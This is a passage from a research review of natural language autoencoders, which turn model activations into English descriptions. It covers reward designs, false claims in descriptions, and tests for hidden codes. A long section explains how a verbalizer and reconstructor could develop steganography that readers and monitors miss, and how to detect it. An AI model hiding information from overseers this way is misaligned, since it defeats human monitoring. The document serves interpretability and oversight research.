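4. From the predicted velocity *v̂*, they calculate an estimate of the noise, *ε̂* = *bxₜ* + *av̂*. If *v̂* is exactly right, so is *ε̂*, because *a*² + *b*² = 1.
5. The verbalizer's reward is the negative of the noise-prediction error, added up over many noise levels:

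*R*(*h*, *z*) = −½ ∫ E‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖² *dλ*, with *λ* running from −8 to 8

Here *λ* = log(*a*²/*b*²) is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. At *λ* = 0 the signal and the noise have equal weight, as in the example with four directions. At *λ* = 8 the signal-to-noise ratio is about 3,000 to 1, and at *λ* = −8 it is about 1 to 3,000.

The reward is related to how probable the activation is given the description:

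log *p*(*h* | *z*) ≥ *R*(*h*, *z*) − *c*(*h*)

The term *c*(*h*) is the same for every description of an activation, so it cancels when GRPO compares them. In the example with four directions, an ideal denoiser would give "it is horizontal" about one bit (log 2, or 0.69 nats) more reward than an uninformative description.

One of two earlier versions that failed used a single, randomly chosen noise level. When the input was almost clean, the reconstructor could recover the activation without using the description, so a mismatched description scored only 0.003 worse than the right one. When the input was mostly noise, the gap was 0.625, but with pure noise the reward is point reconstruction again. In the final version, about 96% of the variation that ranks the descriptions comes from *λ* between −4 and 4.

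The other version had the reconstructor generate complete activations from a description and rewarded the verbalizer when these matched the real activation. The FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but the generated activations became too similar to one another. Outside the 64 directions in which real activations vary most, their variance fell from 96% to 78% of the correct amount. The reconstructor got better at predicting the mean but lost the information about spread that the new reward was supposed to capture.

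### What Flow-NLA changes

Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three target models. For each run, they took the checkpoint with the best average score on three tasks: classification, picking the continuation, and predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Assertion risk is again the share of checkable claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

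| Target model | Reward | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | Assertion risk | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Point | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Point | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
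| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Assertion risk is 12, 17 and 9 percentage points lower with Flow-NLA. On Gemma, the share of claims that pass the check rises from 22% to 39%. Classification and continuation scores change by at most one point. Behaviour scores change by two to four points, some up and some down, but with only 248 test conversations, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

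The paper's charts show 95% bootstrap intervals as shaded bands, without giving their values. With 1,344 test texts, the sampling error on each difference in assertion risk is, by a cautious calculation, at most about 3.5 points either way, and all three reductions are larger than that. Variation between training runs is a greater concern. Two ordinary NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic's and Lek and colleagues' own, differed by 9 points, and two for Gemma-3-12B differed by 5. The reductions on Qwen and Gemma exceed those gaps. The Apertus reduction is in the same direction but has no such comparison.

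Flow-NLA mostly prevents descriptions from getting worse during training. Late in training, assertion risk was near or below its level after the warm start, whereas the usual reward had raised it by up to 11 points. Writing defects grew by 0.23 to 0.32 per description, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 under the usual reward. But 61% to 73% of the checkable claims still failed, so a reader still can't trust any one of them.

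Lek and colleagues had left open whether the new reward would change the balance between usefulness and false claims. In these runs it did, but this is only weak evidence that the blind spot was the cause. If the usual reward ignores useful information, a reward that counts it should make descriptions more informative. The new descriptions were more accurate, but only about as informative as those trained with the usual reward. On the harder test, telling similar texts apart, Flow-NLA matched the usual reward on Apertus and did slightly worse on Qwen and Gemma, because the wrong description misled the judge a little less.

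The improvement might therefore have another cause. Flow-NLA also starts from a differently trained reconstructor and scores descriptions with a moving average of the reconstructor's recent weights, so the reward changes more gradually. Perhaps its verbalizer drifts less from the warm start. Most of the gain in informativeness comes within the first 200 updates, so a verbalizer that changed little after that could keep the gain and avoid some of the later damage. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence from the warm start would test this, as would using the moving average with the ordinary reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how they ran the models also limit what they can attribute to the reward.

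As its developers acknowledge, Flow-NLA still favours claims that predict the activation over claims that the source text supports, so it does not penalise the verbalizer for a false claim that predicts the activation as well as a true one.

### Other changes that use only the activation

The simplest proposal is to remove the logarithm from Anthropic's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this improved the writing but slightly lowered scores on the task about hints in multiple-choice questions. They don't report its effect on false claims. Removing the logarithm is unlikely to be enough, because Lek and colleagues describe their baseline reward as the negative squared error, with no logarithm, and false claims still increased under it.

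Chalnev has suggested a reconstructor that isn't a copy of the target model, because a copy makes guessing the original text an easy way to score well. A separate generative model of activations might make guessing less effective, but Chalnev was unsure how to make such a model use text without recreating the problem. Flow-NLA is close to this idea because its reconstructor models the distribution of activations that fit a description. But it also changes the reward, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the reconstructor alone.

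Rewarding parts of a description separately might also help, since GRPO rewards or penalizes each description as a whole. Chalnev's proposal to reward single tokens appears to be untested, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tried a reward for single clauses that favoured those the reconstruction depended on. It used this reward both in GRPO and in a simpler procedure that samples several descriptions and trains on the best. The reward rose both times, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement at any threshold.

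The verbalizer had raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences. For example, suppose one clause says that a woman lost an umbrella and another says that she was on a bus. Only the first may matter to the reconstruction, but if the verbalizer joins them into one clause, both count.

Even a reward that couldn't be exploited this way might favour false details. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the input. Replacing these details with others of the same kind still lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. On one of Anthropic's public checkpoints, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. The original details may have hinted at the subject, as when Bing Maps was replaced with Stripe Payment. Rewarding whatever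 the reconstructor uses would therefore encourage many of these false names.

Sometimes the activation may not contain the details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that a probe on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA's activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. The paper's solution, RECAP, changes the target model. While that model is being trained, RECAP adds simple classifiers that must be able to read chosen facts from its activations.

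In small models trained on template stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they were correct only 44% to 46% of the time, although they were almost never correct without RECAP. Someone has to choose the facts in advance, as with a probe, and the method can't explain the activations of a model already trained without it.

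### Checking descriptions against known answers

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, and round-trip training could include such questions too. Chalnev proposed this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left it for future work. Adding these questions would penalize wrong answers directly, but the verbalizer might learn to answer correctly and still invent details in its free-form descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues finetuned verbalizers on questions after joint training, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, so what a model learns from one form of question may not carry over to another.

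*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the activation reconstructor. Its method, AVPO, trains a model to recover a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the end of that text. AVPO then samples eight attempts and scores each on whether another model can use it to answer a question about the text's main idea, whether that model can use it to answer one about a detail, and how well the names and numbers match the original. Training teaches the model to favor the higher-scoring attempts.

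After four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, the score for main ideas rose from 0.42 to 0.59 and the score for details from 0.50 to 0.62. The output also became more repetitive. The share of texts in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%, and it reached 56% on Mistral-Small-24B. The same judge model provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so those scores may be too favourable. Zhao and colleagues used a separate model to judge texts unlike those used in training, and there they report far fewer invented patient names than from verbalizers trained on questions.

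AVPO is designed to recover the text, so it doesn't reward reporting a suspicion or plan that the text doesn't mention. A milder option keeps the reconstruction reward and adds a fact check. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds the share of names and numbers in a description that appear word for word in the source. For Maria's sentence, a description that mentioned Maria and Anna would score 0.5 on this check, because only Maria's name is in the sentence.

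Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE rose from 0.413 to 0.419. Language-model judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time (95% interval 75.6% to 89.4%). This suggests that accurate names need not worsen reconstruction. However, the FVE was low for this target model, for which ceselder reached about 0.78. The post also gives no results for 800 more steps without the check. A false claim can easily pass exact matching, as "Maria left her train on the umbrella" would.

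Bazzani and Mossing used a more flexible check. After 500 iterations of ordinary training on Qwen3-8B, they trained for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. Opus received the source text and four possible continuations, and scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. They weighted this score to contribute about half of the variation in the reward. They did this with three separately trained NLAs, and claims about the text became substantially more accurate, though Opus was also the judge in the final evaluation.

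Using the judge throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. For a text about a university's Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with constant supervision described an academic event, probably at a university. The judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements but to penalize errors heavily, so vague statements were safer than specific guesses. With only 50 iterations of supervision, average vagueness rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

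Some of this vagueness may be appropriate, although Bazzani and Mossing treat it as a failure. If the activation doesn't record which university the text is about, "probably at a university" describes the activation better than any name would. A judge who sees only the text can't tell whether the verbalizer left out a detail that the activation contains or correctly avoided guessing.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests offers some evidence of the bias that Lek and colleagues expected from using the source text. The test adds a vector for an unrelated concept to Qwen3-8B's activations while the model reads a document, then checks whether the descriptions mention the concept. They mentioned it less often after the 50 supervised iterations, as one would expect if the verbalizer had learned not to mention things missing from the text. The judge's instructions may add to the effect, since they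 give the lowest score to descriptions that consist mostly of claims the judge can't check, which would include many accounts of the model's internal state.

The bias did not appear in two tests of information that the text doesn't state. The descriptions did not become meaningfully worse at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, or at indicating a writer's native language. A short period of supervision therefore seems a reasonable compromise on this model. Nobody appears to have tried it after Flow-NLA training, where the descriptions would start out more accurate and might need less correction.

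## Whether the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words

A judge who checks a description against the source reads it as ordinary English. The reconstructor may instead be relying on steganography, where the information is carried by features such as the order of the sentences or the choice between two synonyms. The FVE would then be high, but a person could read the whole description without getting the information that produced the score.

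### How two models could settle on a code

A code can develop without planning. Suppose that, by chance, the verbalizer writes "railway" slightly more often than "train" when a sentence is about to end. Training adjusts the reconstructor to use any regularity that reduces its error, so it begins to treat "railway" as a sign that a full stop is coming. Descriptions that follow the pattern then receive a slightly higher reward, which strengthens the pattern. With 20 such choices between two synonyms, a description could distinguish about a million activations without giving a reader any more information.

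Something similar had already happened in image translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps to train a system that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched pairs. One network turned a photograph into a map, another turned the map back into a photograph, and training penalised differences between the original and reconstructed photographs. Two further networks scored how closely the outputs resembled real maps and photographs.

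The rebuilt photographs were suspiciously accurate. One perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found faint variation in parts that looked blank. Adding fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a viewer to notice, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over larger areas, had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine pattern.

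Chu and colleagues explain that many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't record details like the colour of a roof. An ordinary map therefore can't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph, and the networks supplied the missing information through a hidden signal. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the second network produce a chosen photograph, which suggests that it was adapting to the hidden signal. An NLA has the same mismatch, since many different activations could fit one short English description.

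Training is less likely to find a code in text than in images. CycleGAN's training can backpropagate the reconstruction error through the pixels and adjust a faint signal directly. Training a verbalizer can find a code only if the verbalizer happens to write it and gets a higher reward as a result.

### Rewriting the descriptions

JPEG compression exposed CycleGAN's signal because it altered the fine detail and left the visible map almost unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the same idea to text by rewriting their NLAs' descriptions in several ways, giving the new versions to the reconstructor, and measuring how far the FVE fell.

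Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the description and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shuffling would break a code that depends on the order of the bullet points, paraphrasing would break one that depends on the choice of synonyms, and translation replaces nearly all of the English words. The reconstructor must therefore get most of its information from content that translation preserves.

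One other rewrite compressed the description to two or three sentences, and another removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Both lowered the FVE substantially, and their effect may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count either result as clear evidence of steganography, because both rewrites remove content.

This is convincing for the summaries but less so for the coherence rewrites. The description of the text about Jonn Hart gave three incompatible versions of his real name. A reader would lose very little if two were deleted. If such deletions make the reconstruction much worse, the reconstructor is getting information from statements that can't all be true.

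The tests would also miss a code carried by the choice of false details. Suppose the verbalizer adds an invented city to its description of Maria's sentence, writing "Lyon" when a full stop is likely and "Porto" when the sentence will probably continue. A faithful paraphrase or French translation would keep the city, so the reconstructor could still use the signal, while a reader would see only a mistake. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports that codes carried by the meaning of summaries survived two different paraphrasers, even though both lost some of the ordinary content.

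The choice of paraphraser also matters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a weak model may leave out something important, while a capable one, such as a copy of the model under study, might collude with it. For an NLA, such an omission would lower the FVE even if there were no code, while collusion would hide a code by keeping the FVE high.

### What keeps the text in English

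Some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start ended in garbled text while the FVE went up. The reconstructor had learned to get information from strings that meant nothing to a person, which is direct evidence that the reconstruction reward by itself does not favour English.

After the warm start, the verbalizer writes coherent summaries and the reconstructor can read them. If the verbalizer then writes an unfamiliar string, the reconstructor can't yet interpret it, so the reward is usually low.

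The KL penalty also discourages garbled text. If the warm-started verbalizer gives a stray token a probability of one in a million, a verbalizer that always writes that token adds log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, to the divergence. Always picking the same one of two equally likely synonyms adds only log 2, or about 0.69, so twenty such choices add about as much as one garbled token. Because the penalty is much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing a subtle code, fluent descriptions are weak evidence that no code exists.

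Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably lead to steganography, although they have not observed it in their runs. *nla thought anchors* found repetition, garbled tokens and blocks of emoji, but only in descriptions of activations from the target model's incorrect responses. These outputs look more like failures on unusual activations than steganography, because a useful code would probably appear more widely.

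### How mostly false text can rebuild an activation

Zhang and Turner's verbalizer with the deliberately false warm start reached almost the same FVE as the ordinary verbalizer, although nearly all of its claims were false. Zhang and Turner offer two possible explanations.

One possibility is that a few true words carry most of the information used in reconstruction. Zhang and Turner cite an earlier experiment, from *some observations about nla explanations*, on which parts of a description matter. Almost all the descriptions its author read from the released Gemma-3-12B NLA had the same three-paragraph format. The first paragraph names the kind of document and its subject, the second quotes and explains some of the context, and the third describes the final token and what might follow it. The post traces this format to the warm-start prompt, which calls for examples from the text and, at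 the end, an analysis of the last token.

The author generated descriptions for 20,000 random tokens from ordinary documents and another 20,000 from chats, then removed paragraphs from the descriptions before reconstruction. Removing the first two paragraphs together raised the error only slightly, while removing just the third raised it much more. Replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen description was consistently worse than deleting it.

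The post also found that whole words were easier to reconstruct than spaces and punctuation, which fits this explanation. At the word "rhythmic", the model is probably representing something about rhythm, so naming the token gives a lot of information about the activation. Naming a space gives very little, because a space can occur in almost any text.

Zhang and Turner tested the idea by keeping only the last paragraph of each of Claude's warm-start texts. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, while their ordinary run reached 0.70 after about 780. A description of how the text ends therefore scores nearly as well as a full description on this measure.

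The true words in the last paragraph may not be enough on their own. That paragraph often misquotes the phrase around the final token and makes several guesses about what comes next, and the reconstructor may use these too. A simple comparison would be to train a reconstructor on the final token alone. If it reached an FVE of 0.6, most of the score would come from a single word that anyone can look up in the text.

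The last paragraph may also matter less for other kinds of activation. *nla thought anchors*, which studied activations from a model answering questions, found that the first sentence of the description mattered most for reconstruction.

The other explanation is that the false details vary with the source text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If false descriptions of craft workshops tend to mention fishing villages, the mention of a fishing village is a clue that the text is about crafts. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model told to prefer a particular animal also favours particular numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the preference for the animal. Similarly, Claude might invent different falsehoods for different texts, and an NLA trained on them could learn to infer something about the text from the falsehood.

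Some evidence suggests that false details carry information. In Anthropic's deletion experiment, removing a false claim related to the text harmed reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the context, not whether it is true. In the post on fixing NLA rewards, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description, most of them unsupported, lowered the FVE considerably.

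*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, however, found that reversing a single specific claim rarely made much difference. Both results make sense if the information is spread over many details, because changing one would then lose very little of it compared with changing all of them.

Both of Zhang and Turner's explanations could be partly right, but how the false details carry information matters to a reader. If a description names the wrong university, a reader still learns from the name's ordinary associations that the text concerns a university. A link between Lyon and full stops would be a true code, because no reader could guess it. The deletion and replacement experiments can't distinguish these cases.

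### Copying the input

A verbalizer could also do well by repeating the text that the target model has just read. Bazzani and Mossing call this a degenerate solution of the training objective. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers that computed the activation from that text, so it could repeat most of the calculation if given the same text.

The 500-token limit in Anthropic's setup rules out complete copying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some partial copying, but it did not dominate the descriptions. They suggest that with so few tokens available, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does. They accept that copying could still emerge with more training.

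The length limit may offer less protection than this suggests, because the last few dozen tokens could be enough to reconstruct the activation. In a quick follow-up to Zhang and Turner's experiments, the warm start trained a new NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of each text. When the reconstructor received the exact tokens, the FVE was 0.81, compared with 0.70 for Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA. But the verbalizer was very bad at recovering those tokens from the activation, and the FVE for the whole round trip after the warm start was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary run.

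Joint training raised it to 0.67, about the same as the ordinary run. The verbalizer then imitated the source. For a passage of paleo diet recipes, it wrote a new passage about a paleo cookbook, with invented details and the correct final token. For a quotation from Aristophanes about learning from enemies, it wrote about friendship in a similar old-fashioned style.

These preliminary results suggest that the verbalizer failed to copy mainly because exact words are hard to read from one vector. The reward would have favoured an accurate copy, so a more capable verbalizer might copy more, even with a strict length limit.

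Activation oracles have a related weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases text near the activation without extracting any deeper information from the activation itself.

### A bottleneck made of pixels

*Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) replaces the text between the two models with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 32 colours. An encoder converts an activation from layer 14 of LFM3-1.7B, a small language model, into a picture, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the picture. The language model then continues its computation from the rebuilt activation.

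Furuichi and Tan first trained the encoder and decoder only to reconstruct activations, and the pictures in the bottleneck looked like noise. They then added an image loss that pushed each picture to resemble a symbol, such as a ram, chosen from 1,613 symbols to match the concept the activation seemed to represent. This made the pictures more recognisable but reconstruction considerably worse. The reconstruction error was 0.303, compared with 0.144 after equally long training without the image loss, and it reached 0.601 at the positions where the image loss was strongest.

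Even the recognisable pictures contained information beyond their resemblance to a symbol. Furuichi and Tan took the 10% of positions where the pictures were closest to their symbols and changed 1% of the pixels, about ten per picture, to random colours. Similarity to the symbol fell only slightly, from 0.898 to 0.880, but the KL divergence from the original model's next-word predictions more than doubled, from 0.653 to 1.385.

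This doesn't prove that those pixels held a code, because random colours may simply confuse the decoder. A fall in FVE after a paraphrase would be ambiguous for the same reason. The visible image also had some effect of its own. When Furuichi and Tan replaced a picture with the symbol for another concept, the word for that concept entered the model's ten most likely next words in 37 of 72 trials and came first in 14.

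### A test for a hidden code

A good test would change the possible code without changing what a reader learns. Researchers could mark the false details in a description and have a separate model, which has seen neither the source nor the activation, replace each one with another detail of the same kind, such as "Ghent" for "Lyon". Judges would then answer the same questions from both versions without seeing the source. If their answers were equally good but the FVE fell sharply, the reconstructor would be getting something from the choice of details that readers don't.

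The earlier replacement experiment came close to this test, but some of its substitutions, such as Stripe Payment for Bing Maps, also removed hints about the subject. The new test would need substitutes that keep such hints.

Researchers could also give the descriptions to an outside reconstructor trained only on ordinary summaries. A private code that developed during joint training would help the jointly trained reconstructor but not the outside one, so the gap in their performance would grow. A growing gap would not be conclusive, though, because the jointly trained reconstructor also adapts to harmless habits of style. Lek and colleagues found that a separate judge model, given only the descriptions, could tell similar texts apart better after a few hundred updates of joint training than after the warm start, so at least part of the added information doesn't depend on a private code.

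Before using either test, researchers should try it on an NLA with a known code. They could train a verbalizer to mention Lyon before a full stop and Porto elsewhere, let its reconstructor learn the pattern, and check whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a negative result on an ordinary NLA would be very weak evidence that the NLA has no code.

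## Whether the description comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's knowledge

A verbalizer is a complete language model, so its description can include information that comes from its training rather than from the vector it receives. Given the activation at "train" in Maria's sentence, it might recover "umbrella" and add that it was raining, because umbrellas and rain go together. If the target model never represented rain, this is an addition. The verbalizer may also make an omission by leaving out something the vector holds, such as a guess that the sentence is a language exercise. Both errors can occur in plain English with no hidden code, and the reader can't detect either of them from the text.

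### Solving the problem while describing it

Chalnev illustrates an addition with an activation taken partway through a calculation. Suppose the target model reads "Rosa has 12 apples, gives 3 to Tom and packs the rest into 3 boxes", and a researcher wants to know whether the model has already computed that 9 apples remain. The verbalizer receives the activation at "boxes" and writes, "Nine apples remain, so each box will hold three."

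The target model may have subtracted 3 from 12, in which case the activation contains a 9 and the verbalizer read it. But the activation might contain only 12, 3 and the idea of giving something away, and the verbalizer might have done the subtraction itself while writing. It would write the same sentence in both cases. The reward would not correct the mistake, because mentioning 9 narrows down which numbers were in the problem, and the reconstructor can use that even if the target model never calculated 9.

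Information theory doesn't separate the two cases. The verbalizer sees the source text *X* only through the activation *H*, so its description *Z* obeys

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *H*)

The description can't carry more information about the text than the activation does. But an activation that determines 12 and 3 also determines their difference, 9, whether or not the target model has subtracted. The researcher wants to know whether the model has represented the result in a form that its later layers can use, and mutual information doesn't measure that.

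Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could describe structure that isn't in the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of a vector led to which claim. They expect linear probes and SAEs to add less structure of their own, because simple linear operations have less capacity to do so.

### Answers the target model never learned

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that verbalizers draw on their own knowledge. The study covers two methods, neither of which involves a round trip. In one, a verbalizer trained on questions and answers reads a layer's activations for every token of a prompt. In the other, Patchscopes, researchers insert a single activation into a model that has not been trained for the task. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B,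 and in the main experiments each verbalizer was a version of its target.

Li and colleagues first tested verbalizers on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as naming a country's currency. They also asked the same models the questions with the original text instead of activations. For Llama, the trained verbalizer and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral, the trained verbalizer averaged 61%, the text-only model 68%, and Patchscopes 27%. These questions can't be used to tell whether the verbalizers drew on the target model's knowledge, because a verbalizer that recovers "United States" from the activations can supply "dollar" itself.

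To separate the two sources, the researchers invented people, wrote biographies for them, and finetuned the target model on the biographies, which the verbalizer had not seen. In one version, people's attributes matched their names as one would expect from real populations. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often each Llama model gave the right country of origin.

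| Biographies the target model learned | Text only | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% |

The 72% looks like successful reading until one compares it with the 3%. Suppose the target model has learned that a man with a typically Japanese name comes from Brazil. A verbalizer that recovers only the name will probably answer "Japan". This is roughly what happened: when the verbalizer read activations from the model with shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. (The text-only score of 36% is probably too low, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and that model tends to be wordy.)

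The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because the verbalizer may have been unable to name a country it had not encountered in training, but the country may also have been hard to find in the activations. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten.

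In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target model, on the invented biographies. A verbalizer that only translated activations should have scored zero. The question-trained one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses explain some of this, especially for Patchscopes, which produces an answer for every layer of the verbalizer and is scored as correct if any of them is right. But the target model had never been trained on the invented answers, so when the verbalizer gave one, it came from the verbalizer's own training.

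Lek and colleagues cite this work as a warning about verbalizers in general, and I think it applies to NLAs, although the effect sizes may not carry over. Round-trip training rewards the verbalizer for saying "Brazil" if the activation contains Brazil. If the activation contains only the name, saying "Japan" may still help the reconstructor by indicating what kind of name it was. The same worry arises in Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model, where the verbalizer was a copy of that model, so its weights contained the hidden knowledge.

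There is better evidence on NLAs for the case where only the target model has the knowledge. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took verbalizers trained on four ordinary models and applied them unchanged to twelve finetuned copies. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

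The verbalizers can't have learned the secret in training, but they could still infer it. If the target model has just written about something pulling the tides, a verbalizer that can recover that much of the text from the activation can guess "moon". Activations from before the first hint would therefore give much stronger evidence that the secret itself is encoded than activations from after it. It also matters how often the same verbalizer writes "moon" when the target model is hiding "ship".

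### How much one vector gives away

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tentatively answer the worry that a verbalizer adds its own inferences by arguing that it receives only one vector, so it has less to infer from than a model given the whole transcript. Another experiment by Li and colleagues allows a partial test of this argument.

Models trained to recover the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15 scored 95 on BLEU when given every token's activation, and at most 13 when given only the last token's. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one example, the single activation came from "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", and the recovered text was "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

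The researchers then gave the recovered texts to an ordinary language model and asked it the factual questions again. Averaged over the six sets, it answered 64% correctly with texts recovered from all the activations, which matched its accuracy with the original texts. With texts recovered from a single activation, it answered about 31% correctly. So a single activation does give a verbalizer much less information to reason from.

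On the currency questions, the model reading texts recovered from one activation scored 44%. A single vector tends to preserve the kind of text and its general subject but lose names and dates. Anthropic's reply is therefore quite strong for a claim about a particular date, but weaker for a claim such as "this feels like a constructed scenario", which a verbalizer could infer from the general character of the text alone.

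One vector may also summarise more than one word. Chalnev found that descriptions of activations at full stops often read like summaries of the preceding sentence. The reply is also weaker for designs such as Bazzani and Mossing's, which give the verbalizer more than one vector.

The reply was made about evaluation awareness, and researchers could test it on that case. They could recover a rough text from each activation, give only that text to a language model, and ask whether the scenario looks like a test. If the model's answers matched the verbalizer's descriptions on each transcript, the descriptions would be no evidence that the target model had recognized a test.

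### What a probe finds and the description leaves out

Chalnev's results are mostly about what the descriptions omit, although the best-known figure looks like a success. For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description, had the reconstructor turn it into a vector, and checked which of the 1,000 originals was nearest. The correct original was the nearest 95.7% of the time and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time.

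If the verbalizer ignored its input, its descriptions would identify the right activation about once in a thousand tries, so the actual descriptions clearly depend on the activations. But ten independent yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 things, so a description that gives the genre, the subject and the last word may be enough, even if the rest is wrong or missing. A description that changes Alice's apples to Sarah's marbles can still identify the right activation if no other activation in the pool comes from a story about a girl giving away objects.

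*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes a description's provenance (which activation it was written for) from its truth, and treats retrieval as a test of provenance only. The paper also points out that the amount of detail a description needs depends on the alternatives. A coarse description is enough when the alternatives are random, but a pool of similar word problems with different people and numbers would require the details that Chalnev's verbalizer gets wrong. Chalnev is similarly cautious, concluding that retrieval mostly confirms that the cycle works.

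Chalnev used six yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment, tense and language, to measure what the descriptions lacked. GPT-5 answered from the description, with the reconstructor's weighting of the description's tokens as an extra clue, while a linear probe classified the activation directly. The probe did better on all six tasks. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples of each task, so the comparison is unfair as a test of the two methods. It can still show what the descriptions omit, because a probe can reliably read a property from new activations only if they contain that information.

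On language identification, the descriptions scored between 50.7% and 54.8%, barely above chance. Chalnev suspected this was because the verbalizer had been trained only on English text, and trained another version with multilingual text included. That version scored between 78.5% and 85.5%. The target model had not changed, so the activations already contained information about the language, and the first verbalizer had not learned to mention it. The first version's descriptions alone would not have shown that anything was missing.

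The arithmetic results are worse. Chalnev gave the target model expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation at the final space, for 50 problems at each difficulty level. The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. The activations came from layer 18, halfway through the network, so the model might not have calculated the answer yet. To check, Chalnev trained a linear probe at the same position, which got the first digit of the answer right on 100% of the medium problems.

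Chalnev concludes that the activation contains the information and the verbalizer fails to extract it. The activation does determine the first digit, but the probe may have done some of the arithmetic. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a linear probe can add. If the activation records 4 and 7 separately, the probe can learn their logarithms as weights, about 0.60 and 0.85, and add them to get 1.45. This falls between the logarithms of 20 and 30 (1.30 and 1.48), so the first digit is 2. A linear classifier that scores each digit and picks the highest can do this for any two-digit product, even if the target model hasn't multiplied anything, and sums are easier because they don't require logarithms.

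The probe result therefore doesn't settle whether the model had reached 28 by layer 18. Either way, the descriptions left out numbers that the vector determines. They also give no sign that the verbalizer added its own inferences, which was Chalnev's worry. The verbalizer is a finetuned Qwen3-8B, which can surely multiply 4 by 7. It would have written 28 if it had recovered the problem and solved it, but in this test it recovered too little to reason from.

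### Content that may never reach the words

More varied training text fixed most of the problem with languages, but other information may be harder to bring out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it, and the researchers are unsure whether an NLA would find it. They say this limit doesn't seem to have held back their audits so far, but that is mildly reassuring at best, since they might not have noticed what the audits missed.

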